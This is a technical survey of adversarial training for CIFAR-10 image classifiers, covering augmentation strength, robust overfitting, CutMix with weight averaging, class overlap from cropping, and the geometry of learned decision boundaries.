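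Exact collisions between crops are probably too rare to explain a drop of four points or more, since the white crops in the earlier illustration forced an error of less than 0.06 per cent. Near-collisions within 16/255 could be much more common, and the contrastive loss might spread their effect, because a crop shared by horses and deer affects the features of both whole animals. These experiments don't show how large that effect is.

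A direct test would keep the augmentation at full strength and remove only the collisions. Whenever a crop came within 16/255 of a crop from another class, the program would discard it and draw another from the same photograph. It would check each crop against a large stored sample, since it couldn't compare every possible pair. A control run would replace the same number of equally small crops, chosen at random. The discrepancy from the test images would be about the same in both runs. If collisions lower robust accuracy, it should rise clearly in the first run and stay near 37.62 per cent in the control.

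The reverse experiment would be easier. One could start with mild augmentation and replace 0.1, 1 and 5 per cent of the crops in every class with plain white squares, to see how much overlap it takes to lower robust accuracy, and by how much.

### Robust overfitting in supervised training

Supervised adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls late in training. *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training* (Li and Spratling, 2023) gives the example of a ResNet-18 whose accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 48.21 per cent and ended at 42.46. Its accuracy on clean test images rose from 82.50 to 83.99 per cent over the same period, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the decline.

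Several studies from 2020 found that no augmentation clearly beat pad-and-crop with early stopping. Stronger augmentations slowed the decline in robust accuracy late in training, but they didn't raise its peak. Augmentation seems an obvious remedy for overfitting, which usually means that a network has seen too few different images. Adding 500,000 real images from outside CIFAR-10 did eliminate overfitting in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021).

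In experiments by Luo and colleagues, the robust accuracy of DYNACL, a contrastive training method, was still rising after 2,000 passes through the training data, while that of a supervised network fell by 12 points. Strong augmentation may partly explain the difference, but the lack of labels for the network to memorise may also contribute.

### CutMix and weight averaging

Rebuffi and colleagues found that stronger augmentation does raise the peak if one also averages the network's parameters over the course of training. After every training step, they updated a second set of parameters,

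$$\bar\theta\leftarrow 0.999\,\bar\theta+0.001\,\theta$$

and used this running average for testing. The best augmentation they tried was CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to the areas. An image that is 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent truck gets a label of 0.7 cat and 0.3 truck.

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for WideResNet-28-10, which has 36 million parameters. The figure for CutMix without averaging is derived from the reported gain of 3.82 points from combining the predictions of two such networks.

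| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| Pad-and-crop | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% |

Pad-and-crop alone added more than 11 points, so some augmentation is clearly better than none. CutMix seems to have been about three points better than pad-and-crop when averaging was used, but no better when it wasn't.

Averaging parameters helps CutMix much more than pad-and-crop because CutMix produces snapshots that are about equally good but make different errors. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three snapshots from a single CutMix run that had about the same robust accuracy. Out of 10,000 test images, each made an average of 888 errors that the other two did not. Averaging their parameters works rather like letting the three networks vote. With pad-and-crop, robust overfitting makes the later snapshots worse, so including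 more of them eventually lowers the average network's accuracy.

CutMix added at least 2.9 points for every WideResNet that Rebuffi and colleagues tested and about 2 points for two smaller ResNets. The largest network reached 60.07 per cent. On SVHN, CutMix added only half a point. They had expected this because SVHN photographs often contain several digits, which makes CutMix a poor fit.

### Hardness and diversity

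Li and Spratling argue that "strength" combines two properties that affect robustness differently. One is hardness, which they measure with an adversarially trained network M that has never seen augmented images:

$$\text{hardness}=\frac{\text{robust accuracy of }M\text{ on the test images}}{\text{robust accuracy of }M\text{ on the augmented test images}}$$

An augmentation that lowers M's robust accuracy from 46 to 23 per cent has a hardness of 2. The other property, diversity, is how many different versions of an image the augmentation can produce.

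One experiment varied hardness while holding diversity fixed, for example by always cutting out the same region of the image. Robust overfitting became milder as hardness increased. With some transformations, a small increase in hardness raised both clean and robust accuracy. Further increases lowered clean accuracy while robust accuracy continued to rise. Eventually both fell, because the network could no longer fit the training images well enough.

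More diverse augmentation at the same average hardness almost always helped. Li and Spratling increased diversity by choosing among more types of transformation, by varying the part of the image affected, and by varying the strength from image to image. The first two generally improved both clean and robust accuracy, while the third mainly improved clean accuracy.

This led them to replace pad-and-crop with a transformation they call Cropshift. In pad-and-crop, the part of the image that is lost determines where the rest ends up. If the image moves three pixels to the right, it loses three columns on the right and gains three black ones on the left. Cropshift removes a set number of rows and columns, say five and three, then independently chooses a random position for the remaining 29 × 27 pixels on a black background. A single strength can therefore give hundreds of versions of one image.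 Their full recipe, IDBH, combines Cropshift with mirroring, changing colour or shape, and erasing a random rectangle.

The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack for models without weight averaging. AutoAugment applies transformations that an automated search chose for ordinary training, and Cutout blanks out a square of the image. The narrow network is a WideResNet-34 with a tenth of the usual width.

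| Augmentation | ResNet-18, peak | ResNet-18, end of training | Narrow network, peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring and pad-and-crop | 48.21% | 42.46% | 45.11% |
| Cutout | 49.18% | 47.75% | 45.22% |
| CutMix | 49.73% | 48.09% | 45.10% |
| AutoAugment | 49.15% | 48.71% | 42.62% |
| IDBH | 50.74% | 49.99% | 46.15% |

Of these recipes, only IDBH produced a ResNet-18 that was clearly more robust at the end of training than the pad-and-crop network was at its peak. Cropshift contributed only a small part of this improvement. When Li and Spratling replaced it with pad-and-crop and retuned IDBH, peak robustness fell by 0.6 points.

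The same AutoAugment recipe raised the peak robust accuracy of ResNet-18 by 0.9 points but lowered that of the narrow network by 2.5 points. Both networks trained on the same kind of augmented images, with the same overlap between classes, so overlap alone can't explain the difference, and network capacity must matter too. *AROID* (2023), which trains a second network to choose augmentations for each image, also assumes that the best augmentation hardness differs between models.

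*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) also attributes the benefit of augmentation to diversity, using a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. RandAugment, which picks random transformations from a list, improved robustness. When the researchers used each transformation alone, only the change of contrast helped. Solarize, which inverts bright pixels, was clearly harmful on its own but still helped as part of the mixture.

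That last result doesn't entirely hold on the full dataset. When Rebuffi and colleagues removed Solarize and two other harmful transformations from RandAugment, robust accuracy rose from 55.46 to 56.51 per cent. A more varied mixture is evidently not always better if some of its transformations are harmful enough.

### Do the newer augmentations work on their own?

Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) seem to contradict these gains in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*. They tested CutMix, Cutout, generated images and two methods that blend images, each with ten probabilities of augmenting an image. Used alone, CutMix and both blending methods made networks much less robust than no augmentation did. Robustness clearly improved only when they added classical augmentations such as mirroring, pad-and-crop, rotation and mild colour changes.

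However, these networks had ordinary training, not adversarial training. The main results also use a budget of 1/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.1 in ℓ2, because attacks at 8/255 succeeded on nearly every image regardless of augmentation. The experiment shows that CutMix alone doesn't make an ordinary network robust, but not that it can't improve adversarial training. It is also a reason to be cautious about studies that test a new augmentation only in combination with old ones, because the old ones may be responsible for much of the result.

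### Why the contrastive augmentations hurt supervised training

Luo and colleagues also tried their augmentations in supervised adversarial training, where strong settings again lowered performance. Supervised training has less to gain from crops that link images of the same class, because the labels already group those images. But that doesn't explain why CutMix and Cutout can help while strong cropping hurts.

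The amount of the image removed doesn't fully explain how augmentation strength affects robustness. At full strength, a random crop removes 45 per cent of the image on average. Cutout and CutMix also remove a lot, since they worked best in Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments with a 20 × 20 pixel window, which covers up to 39 per cent of the image. But about 22 per cent of the crops remove more than 70 per cent of the image, which is far more than that window can cover.

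The augmentations differ more in how they treat the remaining pixels. A random resized crop enlarges them, which blurs fine detail and changes the size of every object, while CutMix, Cutout and Cropshift keep them at their original size. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect that augmentation for adversarial training has to preserve low-level features such as fine detail, which would also explain why blending two whole images worked less well than pasting patches. Another advantage of CutMix is that it adjusts the label when it covers part of the object, while a random crop always keeps the full label.

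One of their results suggests that an augmentation can do serious harm with little or no class overlap. Invert replaces every colour value v with 1 − v, so it leaves the distance between two inverted images unchanged:

$$|(1-x_i)-(1-z_i)|=|x_i-z_i|$$

Training with Invert gave a robust accuracy 5 to 7 points below the median of the 15 transformations tested. An inverted photograph of a cat could in principle match an ordinary photograph of a dog, but this must be extremely rare for whole images, so a mismatch between training and test images is a more likely cause. Such a mismatch is therefore a serious alternative explanation for the results of Luo and colleagues, although overlapping crops may also do harm.

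The hardness of the augmentation could reconcile most of the findings. Pad-and-crop is easy enough for almost any network to fit, and CutMix or a tuned mixture suits a network with some spare capacity. The full contrastive mixture may be too hard for a supervised ResNet-18. Testing this would require measuring the mixture's hardness on Li and Spratling's scale, then training larger networks with it.

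### Extra and generated images

Additional images have since raised robust accuracy further than augmentation has. In 2021, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with CutMix and no extra images was 60.07 per cent. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) reached 64.20 per cent by adding images from a generative model trained without external data. The current best result, 73.71 per cent, used 300 million generated images.

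Augmentation may matter less once there are enough training images. Rebuffi and colleagues found that, with 500,000 extra real images, CutMix lowered the robust accuracy of WideResNet-28-10 from 63.05 to 62.06 per cent and raised that of the much larger WideResNet-70-16 only from 65.88 to 66.56 per cent. They suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity to use all the data.

The experiments on augmentation strength described here date from 2021 to 2024, and none varied that strength when training with hundreds of millions of generated images. If the hardness account is right, strong crops would probably reduce robustness in such training unless the network were very large, because the generated images already supply diversity and the crops would mostly add hardness.

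## How does class overlap shape the learned decision boundary?

Where two classes overlap and are equally common, many boundaries are equally accurate. If one class is more common there, the most accurate boundary puts the whole overlap on that class's side. A flexible network may instead fit every training label, which produces a tangled boundary that is easy to attack. The evidence for these effects comes from artificial data and mislabeled data. None of the studies discussed below measured the boundary of a network whose classes overlapped because of cropping, so applying these findings to cropping is an inference.

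### Two classes on a line

Suppose each picture is a single number. Pictures of class A lie evenly between 0 and 0.6, and pictures of class B lie evenly between 0.4 and 1, so a picture between 0.4 and 0.6 could belong to either class. A classifier answers "A" below a threshold t and "B" above it. If t is in the overlap and the classes are equally common, the error is

$$\frac12\left[\frac{0.6-t}{0.6}+\frac{t-0.4}{0.6}\right]=\frac16$$

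Moving the threshold to the right classifies more images of class A correctly but misclassifies equally many more of class B. The total number of errors stays the same, so the data give no reason to prefer one position over another.

An attacker with a budget of 0.05 can push pictures of A across the threshold if they lie up to 0.05 below it, and pictures of B if they lie up to 0.05 above it. This raises the error to 1/4, again wherever the threshold lies in the overlap. The optimal transport formula for two classes also gives 1/4, so a more complicated boundary couldn't do better.

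Suppose A is three times as common as B. Each step the threshold takes to the right classifies three more pictures of A correctly for every additional picture of B it misclassifies, so the best threshold moves to the right-hand end of the overlap.

| Class frequencies | Budget | Best threshold | Share of A lost | Share of B lost | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | Anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 | Depends on t | Depends on t | 1/6 |
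| Equal | 0.05 | Anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65 | Depends on t | Depends on t | 1/4 |
| A three times as common | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| A three times as common | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 |

Under attack, the best threshold lies outside the overlap. No picture of class A is above 0.6, but the most robust classifier labels everything up to 0.65 as A, because an attacker can move pictures of A that far. It misclassifies half of class B under attack. Even without an attack, its error is 10.4 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for a threshold of 0.6. Overlapping classes can therefore force a trade-off between robustness and accuracy that well-separated classes don't.

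The most accurate label for an image in the overlap depends on how common each class is there, not in the whole dataset. CIFAR-10 has as many bird images as cat images, but if the bird photographs produce more plain white crops than the cat photographs do, the most accurate label for a white crop is "bird".

### Fitting every training label

Large networks can usually fit all their training labels, even when nearly identical pictures have different labels. Suppose we draw 1,000 training pictures from the line, half from each class. About 333 will fall in the overlap, with their labels in random order. A classifier that fits them all has to change its prediction about 166 times between 0.4 and 0.6.

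Switching between classes many times within the overlap hardly affects clean accuracy. The classifier is right about half the time on new pictures in the overlap, so its error is still about 1/6, or 16.7 per cent. But an attacker who can change a picture by only 0.005 can reach a switch from almost anywhere in the overlap, which raises the error to about 1/3. With a single threshold, the same attack would raise it only to 17.5 per cent.

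Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved a general result of this kind for wrong labels. Suppose k small balls of radius ρ together contain at least a share c₁ of the data. Each ball contains at least c₂/k of the data, and all the pictures in a ball truly belong to one class. Each training label is then flipped with probability η. If the number of training pictures m satisfies

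$$m\ \ge\ \frac{k}{\eta\,c_2}\,\ln\frac{k}{\delta}$$

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has a robust error of at least c₁ at a budget of 2ρ.

With enough training pictures, every ball almost certainly contains at least one wrong label. Two pictures in the same ball are at most 2ρ apart, so an attacker can turn any picture in the ball into the mislabelled one, which a classifier that fits all the training labels gets wrong. For example, suppose 100 separate balls each contain 1 per cent of the data, and 1 per cent of the labels are wrong. With about 92,000 training pictures, there is a 99 per cent chance that an attacker can defeat such a classifier on every picture.

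CIFAR-10 photographs aren't clustered as tightly as the theorem assumes. At a budget of 8/255, the theorem's balls would be 8/255 wide, but even after random relabelling, the closest training images with different labels were 0.125 apart, about four times that distance. A classifier could therefore fit a wrong label and still classify almost every other photograph correctly. Sanyal and colleagues accept that memorised wrong labels explain only part of real networks' vulnerability. Small crops of plain backgrounds may cluster much more tightly, so they might fit the theorem's assumptions better, but nobody seems to have checked.

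In another example by Sanyal and colleagues, whether fitting wrong labels does harm depends on which rules the classifier can represent. All pictures lie on a line, within 1/4 of certain whole numbers, and a hidden rule about the binary digits of the nearest whole number determines the class. A learner restricted to such rules can't fit the wrong labels. It effectively takes a majority vote around each whole number, so it is perfectly accurate and robust at any budget below 1/4. A learner that can use any collection of intervals can fit every wrong label by putting a tiny interval around each mislabelled picture. Its clean accuracy can still be perfect, but with enough training pictures, its robust error is at least 10 per cent.

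MNIST and CIFAR-10 also contain wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues found some by inspecting the training images that adversarially trained networks misclassified. These networks had failed to fit some of the wrong labels, but they had also failed to fit some unusual images with correct labels, and this second failure partly explains their lower accuracy on clean images. Adding more wrong labels to MNIST made networks more vulnerable to attack when they fitted all of those labels.

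The classwise distance wouldn't reveal most of these labelling errors. A photograph of a cat labelled "dog" can still be far from every other photograph in the dataset, so it needn't reduce the smallest distance between classes, even though it may bend the decision boundary around itself.

Adversarial training can create wrong labels when an attack changes what an image shows. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) cites a 2022 paper by Dong, Liu and Shang that links label noise to robust overfitting. Attacks at 8/255 seem to make only several per cent of CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, so these wrong labels can explain only part of robust overfitting unless they affect the decision boundary around many other images.

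### Why adversarial training favours short boundaries

Adversarial training discourages the many switches between classes that come from fitting every label. On the line with equally common classes, a single threshold at 0.5 and a classifier that switches at 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 both have an error of 1/6 without an attack. At an attack budget of 0.05, the error rises to 1/4 for the single threshold and to 1/3 for the classifier with three switches, which then gets every picture in the overlap wrong.

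Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, studied this preference for two classes. Label class A as 0 and class B as 1, and let f(x) be the classifier's output. If the loss is the absolute difference between output and label, adversarial training minimises the ordinary loss plus

$$\int\Big(\sup_{B(x,\varepsilon)}f-f(x)\Big)\mu_0(x)\,dx+\int\Big(f(x)-\inf_{B(x,\varepsilon)}f\Big)\mu_1(x)\,dx$$

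μ₀ and μ₁ are the densities of the two classes, each weighted by how common the class is. The supremum and infimum are the highest and lowest outputs an attacker can reach from x. The sum measures how far, on average, an attacker can push the output towards the wrong label. This quantity divided by ε is a nonlocal total variation.

Both classifiers have an ordinary error of 1/6. The extra term adds 1/12 for the single threshold, for a total of 1/4, and 1/6 for the classifier with three switches, for a total of 1/3. The shorter boundary therefore has the lower total.

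Lunk and colleagues proved a related result for networks with one hidden layer. They minimised the loss plus this extra term and weight decay. As the training set and the network grow and both penalties shrink at suitable rates, the trained networks approach a function with the lowest possible ordinary loss. If several functions reach that loss, the limit is one that minimises

$$\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_*\,\big(\mu_0(x)+\mu_1(x)\big)\,dx+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

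The first part is the function's average steepness, and the second measures how complex a network must be to represent the function. The norm used to measure the gradient depends on the attack. For ℓ∞ attacks, it is the sum of the absolute slopes, which favours functions that change with only a few pixel values.

They illustrated this with points in a square that runs from −1 to 1 in each direction. In the inner square, from −0.5 to 0.5, each label has a 50 per cent probability. Outside it, one label has a 90 per cent probability in an L-shaped region, and the other has the same probability in the rest. The best possible accuracy is 80 per cent, and any boundary through the inner square can achieve it.

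With 1,000 training points, ordinary training produced a jagged boundary through the inner square that fit individual points. Adversarial training and the total-variation penalty both gave much shorter boundaries, which ran partly parallel to the axes when the attack was limited in ℓ∞ and roughly diagonally when it was limited in ℓ2. The ordinary network was the least robust to attack, though it was the most accurate without one.

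The theorem doesn't directly describe networks trained on photographs. It assumes that the two classes fill the whole region without gaps, whereas photographs are far apart in pixel space. It also holds in the limit as the attack budget shrinks to zero, and the extra term matches standard adversarial training exactly only for certain losses. The toy experiment is still good evidence that adversarial training can produce a much simpler boundary than ordinary training where the labels are ambiguous.

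### Adding ambiguous images to the training set

Kienitz and colleagues tested what happens when a training set contains images that may not fit their labels. They used the critical points of CIFAR-10, which are unusually close mixtures of images from another class. Most of these look like blurred photographs with no clear object.

Adding the 132 critical points found by their stricter criterion to the full training set had no measurable effect. They then mixed these points with small random samples of ordinary training images to increase the points' share of the data. As this share rose, clean test accuracy fell, but accuracy against FGSM, a single-step attack, rose. The test therefore shows no harm to robustness, although FGSM is a weak attack and the small training sets kept clean accuracy low throughout.

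In a larger experiment, they added the 26,608 critical points from their looser criterion to all 50,000 training images, making about 35 per cent of the training set ambiguous. They labelled the added points either as the original image's class or as the class whose images made up the mixture. On CIFAR-10, clean test accuracy fell with the original labels and rose with the other class's labels. On SVHN, it fell with both.

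The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with some common kinds of damage. These are random or fixed changes, not attacks designed to fool the network.

| Training set | Gaussian noise | Impulse noise | Zoom blur | Gaussian blur | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 52.1% | 53.7% | 63.8% | 32.4% | 35.2% |
| With critical points, original label | 60.0% | 58.4% | 60.7% | 42.3% | 34.2% |
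| With critical points, other class's label | 52.6% | 54.6% | 62.5% | 27.3% | 29.2% |

Kienitz and colleagues conclude that training with such points hurts performance because they act as label noise, but the results are more mixed. Keeping the original label raised accuracy on all four kinds of noise they tested, and on Gaussian blur by almost ten points. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the image. An average of many dog photographs is a new kind of dog image for training, even if a person can't recognize anything in it, which may be why the "dog" label helped on CIFAR-10.

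A cleaner test would give the same image conflicting labels, such as by labelling plain white squares as each class in turn. Kienitz and colleagues gave all the added points one kind of label or the other, so they tested doubtful labels more than direct conflicts between classes.

### Boundaries measured around CIFAR-10 images

We can't infer from toy examples how close a real network's decision boundary lies to an image or how much the boundary bends. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measures both around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and compares ordinary networks with networks adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

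For each image, they searched for the shortest change that altered the predicted class. They then searched for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, and continued until they had 50 directions. This search can miss a shorter change, so the distances are upper limits.

The table shows how many of 100 images kept their correct label when a change of a given length was allowed in the first or tenth direction. The numbers are calculated from the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report for ResNet-50.

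| ℓ2 length of the change | Ordinary, first direction | Ordinary, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, first direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

The ordinary network's boundary was within 0.25 of 98 images. Half the smallest ℓ2 distance between training images of different classes is about 1.4, so the boundary is much closer to these images than it needs to be to separate the classes. Adversarial training moved the boundary several times farther from the images, though a reader could take the paper's abstract to mean the opposite.

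Paiton and colleagues also tried 100 random directions among those they had found. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they included more directions, and the boundary usually stayed close between those directions too. They take this as evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or come from sharp spikes in the boundary. The result also suggests that small pockets around memorised labels aren't the main reason ordinary networks are vulnerable.

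However, Paiton and colleagues left out the random directions in which the boundary lay beyond the range of valid pixel values. These made up as many as 60 per cent of directions for the ordinary network and 40 per cent for the adversarially trained one, so the average distances describe only the boundary that valid images can reach. The researchers also measured around correctly classified test images, where pockets caused by mislabelled training images may be rare.

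To measure curvature, they considered the surface where two classes have the same score:

$$B_{ij}=\{x:\ f_i(x)=f_j(x)\}$$

The principal curvatures at a point on the decision boundary describe how strongly it bends in different directions, and are all zero where it is flat. Curvature was measured at ten boundary points for each of 50 images. Every measured point had both positive and negative curvatures, so the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially near the images. How a network was trained affected distance and curvature much more than its architecture did.

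### Can a boundary be flatter and more complex?

The flatter boundaries seem to contradict other researchers' finding that robust networks have more complex boundaries. Kienitz and colleagues compared robust networks with networks of the same design retrained without robust methods. The robust networks mostly kept the original label for the 132 critical points, while the retrained networks in the study's main table kept it for only 50 to 62 per cent. Keeping the original label requires a boundary that bends, because no flat boundary can separate a mixture from all the images in it.

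These findings are compatible because a boundary can be nearly flat near each image and still need many pieces to pass between all the images at a safe distance. Similarly, each side of an octagon is flat, but one straight line can't separate its inside from its outside.

Sanyal and colleagues constructed a case with no wrong labels in which robustness requires a boundary more complex than a straight line. The data form small discs centred on points of a grid, and the classes alternate like the squares of a chessboard. The data include only discs along a diagonal, so a straight line can separate the classes, but it must pass close to some of the discs. A chessboard-shaped boundary stays farther from all of them. The proof guarantees only a small difference, with a robust error of at least 0.05 per cent for any straight line and zero for the chessboard. It still shows that the simplest accurate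 boundary may not be the most robust.

Adversarial training may therefore simplify the boundary where classes overlap, because extra bends there add to the error under attack without improving clean accuracy. It may complicate the boundary between classes that are separate but close, where extra bends can give the classifier the margin it needs on both sides. None of these studies tested both effects in the same network.

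### Which classes lie nearby?

Paiton and colleagues also recorded which wrong class each of the 50 changes led to. They measured the variety of these classes using entropy, which is zero when every change leads to the same class and rises as the changes spread more evenly over several classes. In ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes (from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer) but lowered it for birds and ships.

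Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial training surrounds images with a wider range of classes and makes the nearest classes less closely related in meaning. The evidence for individual classes is weak because there were only ten images of each. In the larger WideResNet, entropy rose for only six of the ten classes. For cats, it fell from 1.53 to 1.41 in that network but rose from 1.56 to 1.97 in ResNet-50. They also didn't compare the neighbouring classes with the distances between classes in the data, so we can't tell whether a boundary is closest where the training images of different classes are closest.

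Wei and colleagues studied how classes relate inside the network. They call a feature that supports more than one class a cross-class feature. For example, cars and trucks both have wheels, so a feature that responds to wheels can support both answers while ruling out a bird or a frog.

Let g(x)_j be the value of feature j in the last layer, and W[i, j] its weight in the score for class i. The product of the two is the feature's contribution to that score. For each class i, they averaged these contributions over attacked test images of the class to get a vector A_i, then compared the vectors of different classes:

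$$C[i,j]=\frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|_2\,\|A_j\|_2},\qquad \mathrm{CAS}=\sum_{i\ne j}\max\big(C[i,j],0\big)$$

CAS stands for class attribution similarity. With ten classes, it ranges from 0, when no two classes rely on similar features, to 90, when all ten rely on the same ones.

The table shows CAS and robust accuracy for networks trained on CIFAR-10 at three ℓ∞ budgets. The best checkpoint is the point in training with the highest robust accuracy.

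| Point in training | CAS, budget 8/255 | CAS, budget 12/255 | CAS, budget 16/255 | Robust accuracy, budget 8/255 | Robust accuracy, budget 12/255 | Robust accuracy, budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After ten passes | 16.7 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 36.9% | 29.8% | 23.8% |
| Best checkpoint | 25.6 | 18.9 | 17.5 | 47.8% | 38.7% | 31.3% |
| End of training | 9.0 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 42.5% | 34.1% | 28.1% |

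Wei and colleagues suggest that features shared between classes help early in training but hinder it once the training loss is low. For example, wheels in a picture of a car raise the score for "truck", although the picture is labelled only "car". To lower the loss further, the network relies more on features found in only one class and memorises training images, and its robust accuracy on test images falls.

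They also proved this for an artificial dataset with three classes, in which each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. Above a certain attack budget, adversarial training removes the shared features from a simple linear classifier, even though giving them more weight would make it more accurate under attack. Softened labels, which give some probability to the other classes, let the classifier keep the shared features at larger budgets.

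CAS alone can't explain robust accuracy. At a budget of 8/255, CAS was almost twice as high after ten passes as at the end of training, but robust accuracy was lower. The experiments show that the loss of shared features accompanies robust overfitting. The artificial example gives a plausible cause, but Wei and colleagues didn't change the overlap between classes in the photographs.

Two classes can share a feature without overlapping. A photograph of a car and a photograph of a truck can both show wheels and still be far apart in pixel space. Cropping could make the classes overlap by leaving only a wheel in each picture. If so, a label that splits the probability between "car" and "truck" would describe the crop better than either label alone, and training with that label would reward the network less for memorising which crop came from which photograph.

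### How much augmentation guarantees a safe distance?

Augmentation can also push the boundary away from training images, since a network that fits several altered copies of an image can't place its boundary among them arbitrarily. Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, calculated how many copies are needed to guarantee a positive margin, where the margin is the smallest distance from any original training image to the boundary. The guarantee applies to every classifier that fits the augmented data.

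Guaranteeing any margin above zero for a flat boundary in d dimensions requires at least d + 1 augmented points, which is 3,073 for CIFAR-10. If the best boundary is already known, d + 1 points are also enough to achieve the best possible margin. If each augmented point has to stay within a fixed distance of an original image, some datasets need at least as many augmented points as original images.

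Random noise is much less efficient. Suppose all the augmented points come from adding noise of ℓ2 length r in random directions, and let M be the number of these points. With probability at least 1 − δ, the guaranteed margin is at most

$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M+2\ln(1/\delta)}{d}}$$

For CIFAR-10 with 50 noisy copies of each training image, M is 2.5 million. With δ = 0.01, the guaranteed margin is at most about 11 per cent of the noise length. M would have to be about 10⁶⁶⁵ for this limit to reach the full noise length.

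Longer noise helps because a random direction in d = 3,072 dimensions usually runs almost parallel to the boundary. If a flat boundary with margin γ separates the original images, the formula of Rajput and colleagues implies that 2.5 million points with noise about 10γ long would almost certainly remain separable. With on the order of d² copies per image, noise of a suitable length guarantees a constant fraction of the best possible margin. For CIFAR-10, that means around 470 billion augmented images, ignoring constant factors. But if the noise is much longer than √d times γ, the classes can mix so that no flat boundary separates them.

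The analysis also covers some curved boundaries, those of classifiers that give the same label to every mixture of nearby training points that share a label. A nearest-neighbour classifier does this when the points are close enough together. With augmented points near the originals, guaranteeing a positive margin for every dataset takes roughly d + 1 points per image, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10 that is about 154 million points, more than the 100 million crops produced by 1,000 passes of contrastive training. These counts are enough even for the worst classifier that fits the data, so a trained network may have a good margin with far fewer points.

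Random crops often fall outside this theory, as Rajput and colleagues note, because they can move an image a long way in ℓ2. Random noise is also very unlikely to turn a bird into a cat, while cropping can turn images of both into the same white square. Identical images then have different labels, so no classifier can have a positive margin on both, and adding more copies only repeats the conflict.

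The line example suggests that a network should give exact duplicates among such crops their most common label, but may fit different labels to near-duplicates and draw a tangled boundary between them. Adversarial training should discourage these tangles. How far this affects whole photographs is unknown, but one could test it by applying Paiton and colleagues' measurements to networks trained at different crop strengths and comparing photographs with plain corners to photographs without them. If overlapping crops bend the boundary only locally, stronger cropping should bring it closer to crops of plain backgrounds but not to whole photographs. If the effect spreads through shared features, the boundary should also move closer to whole photographs, especially those that produced the colliding crops.
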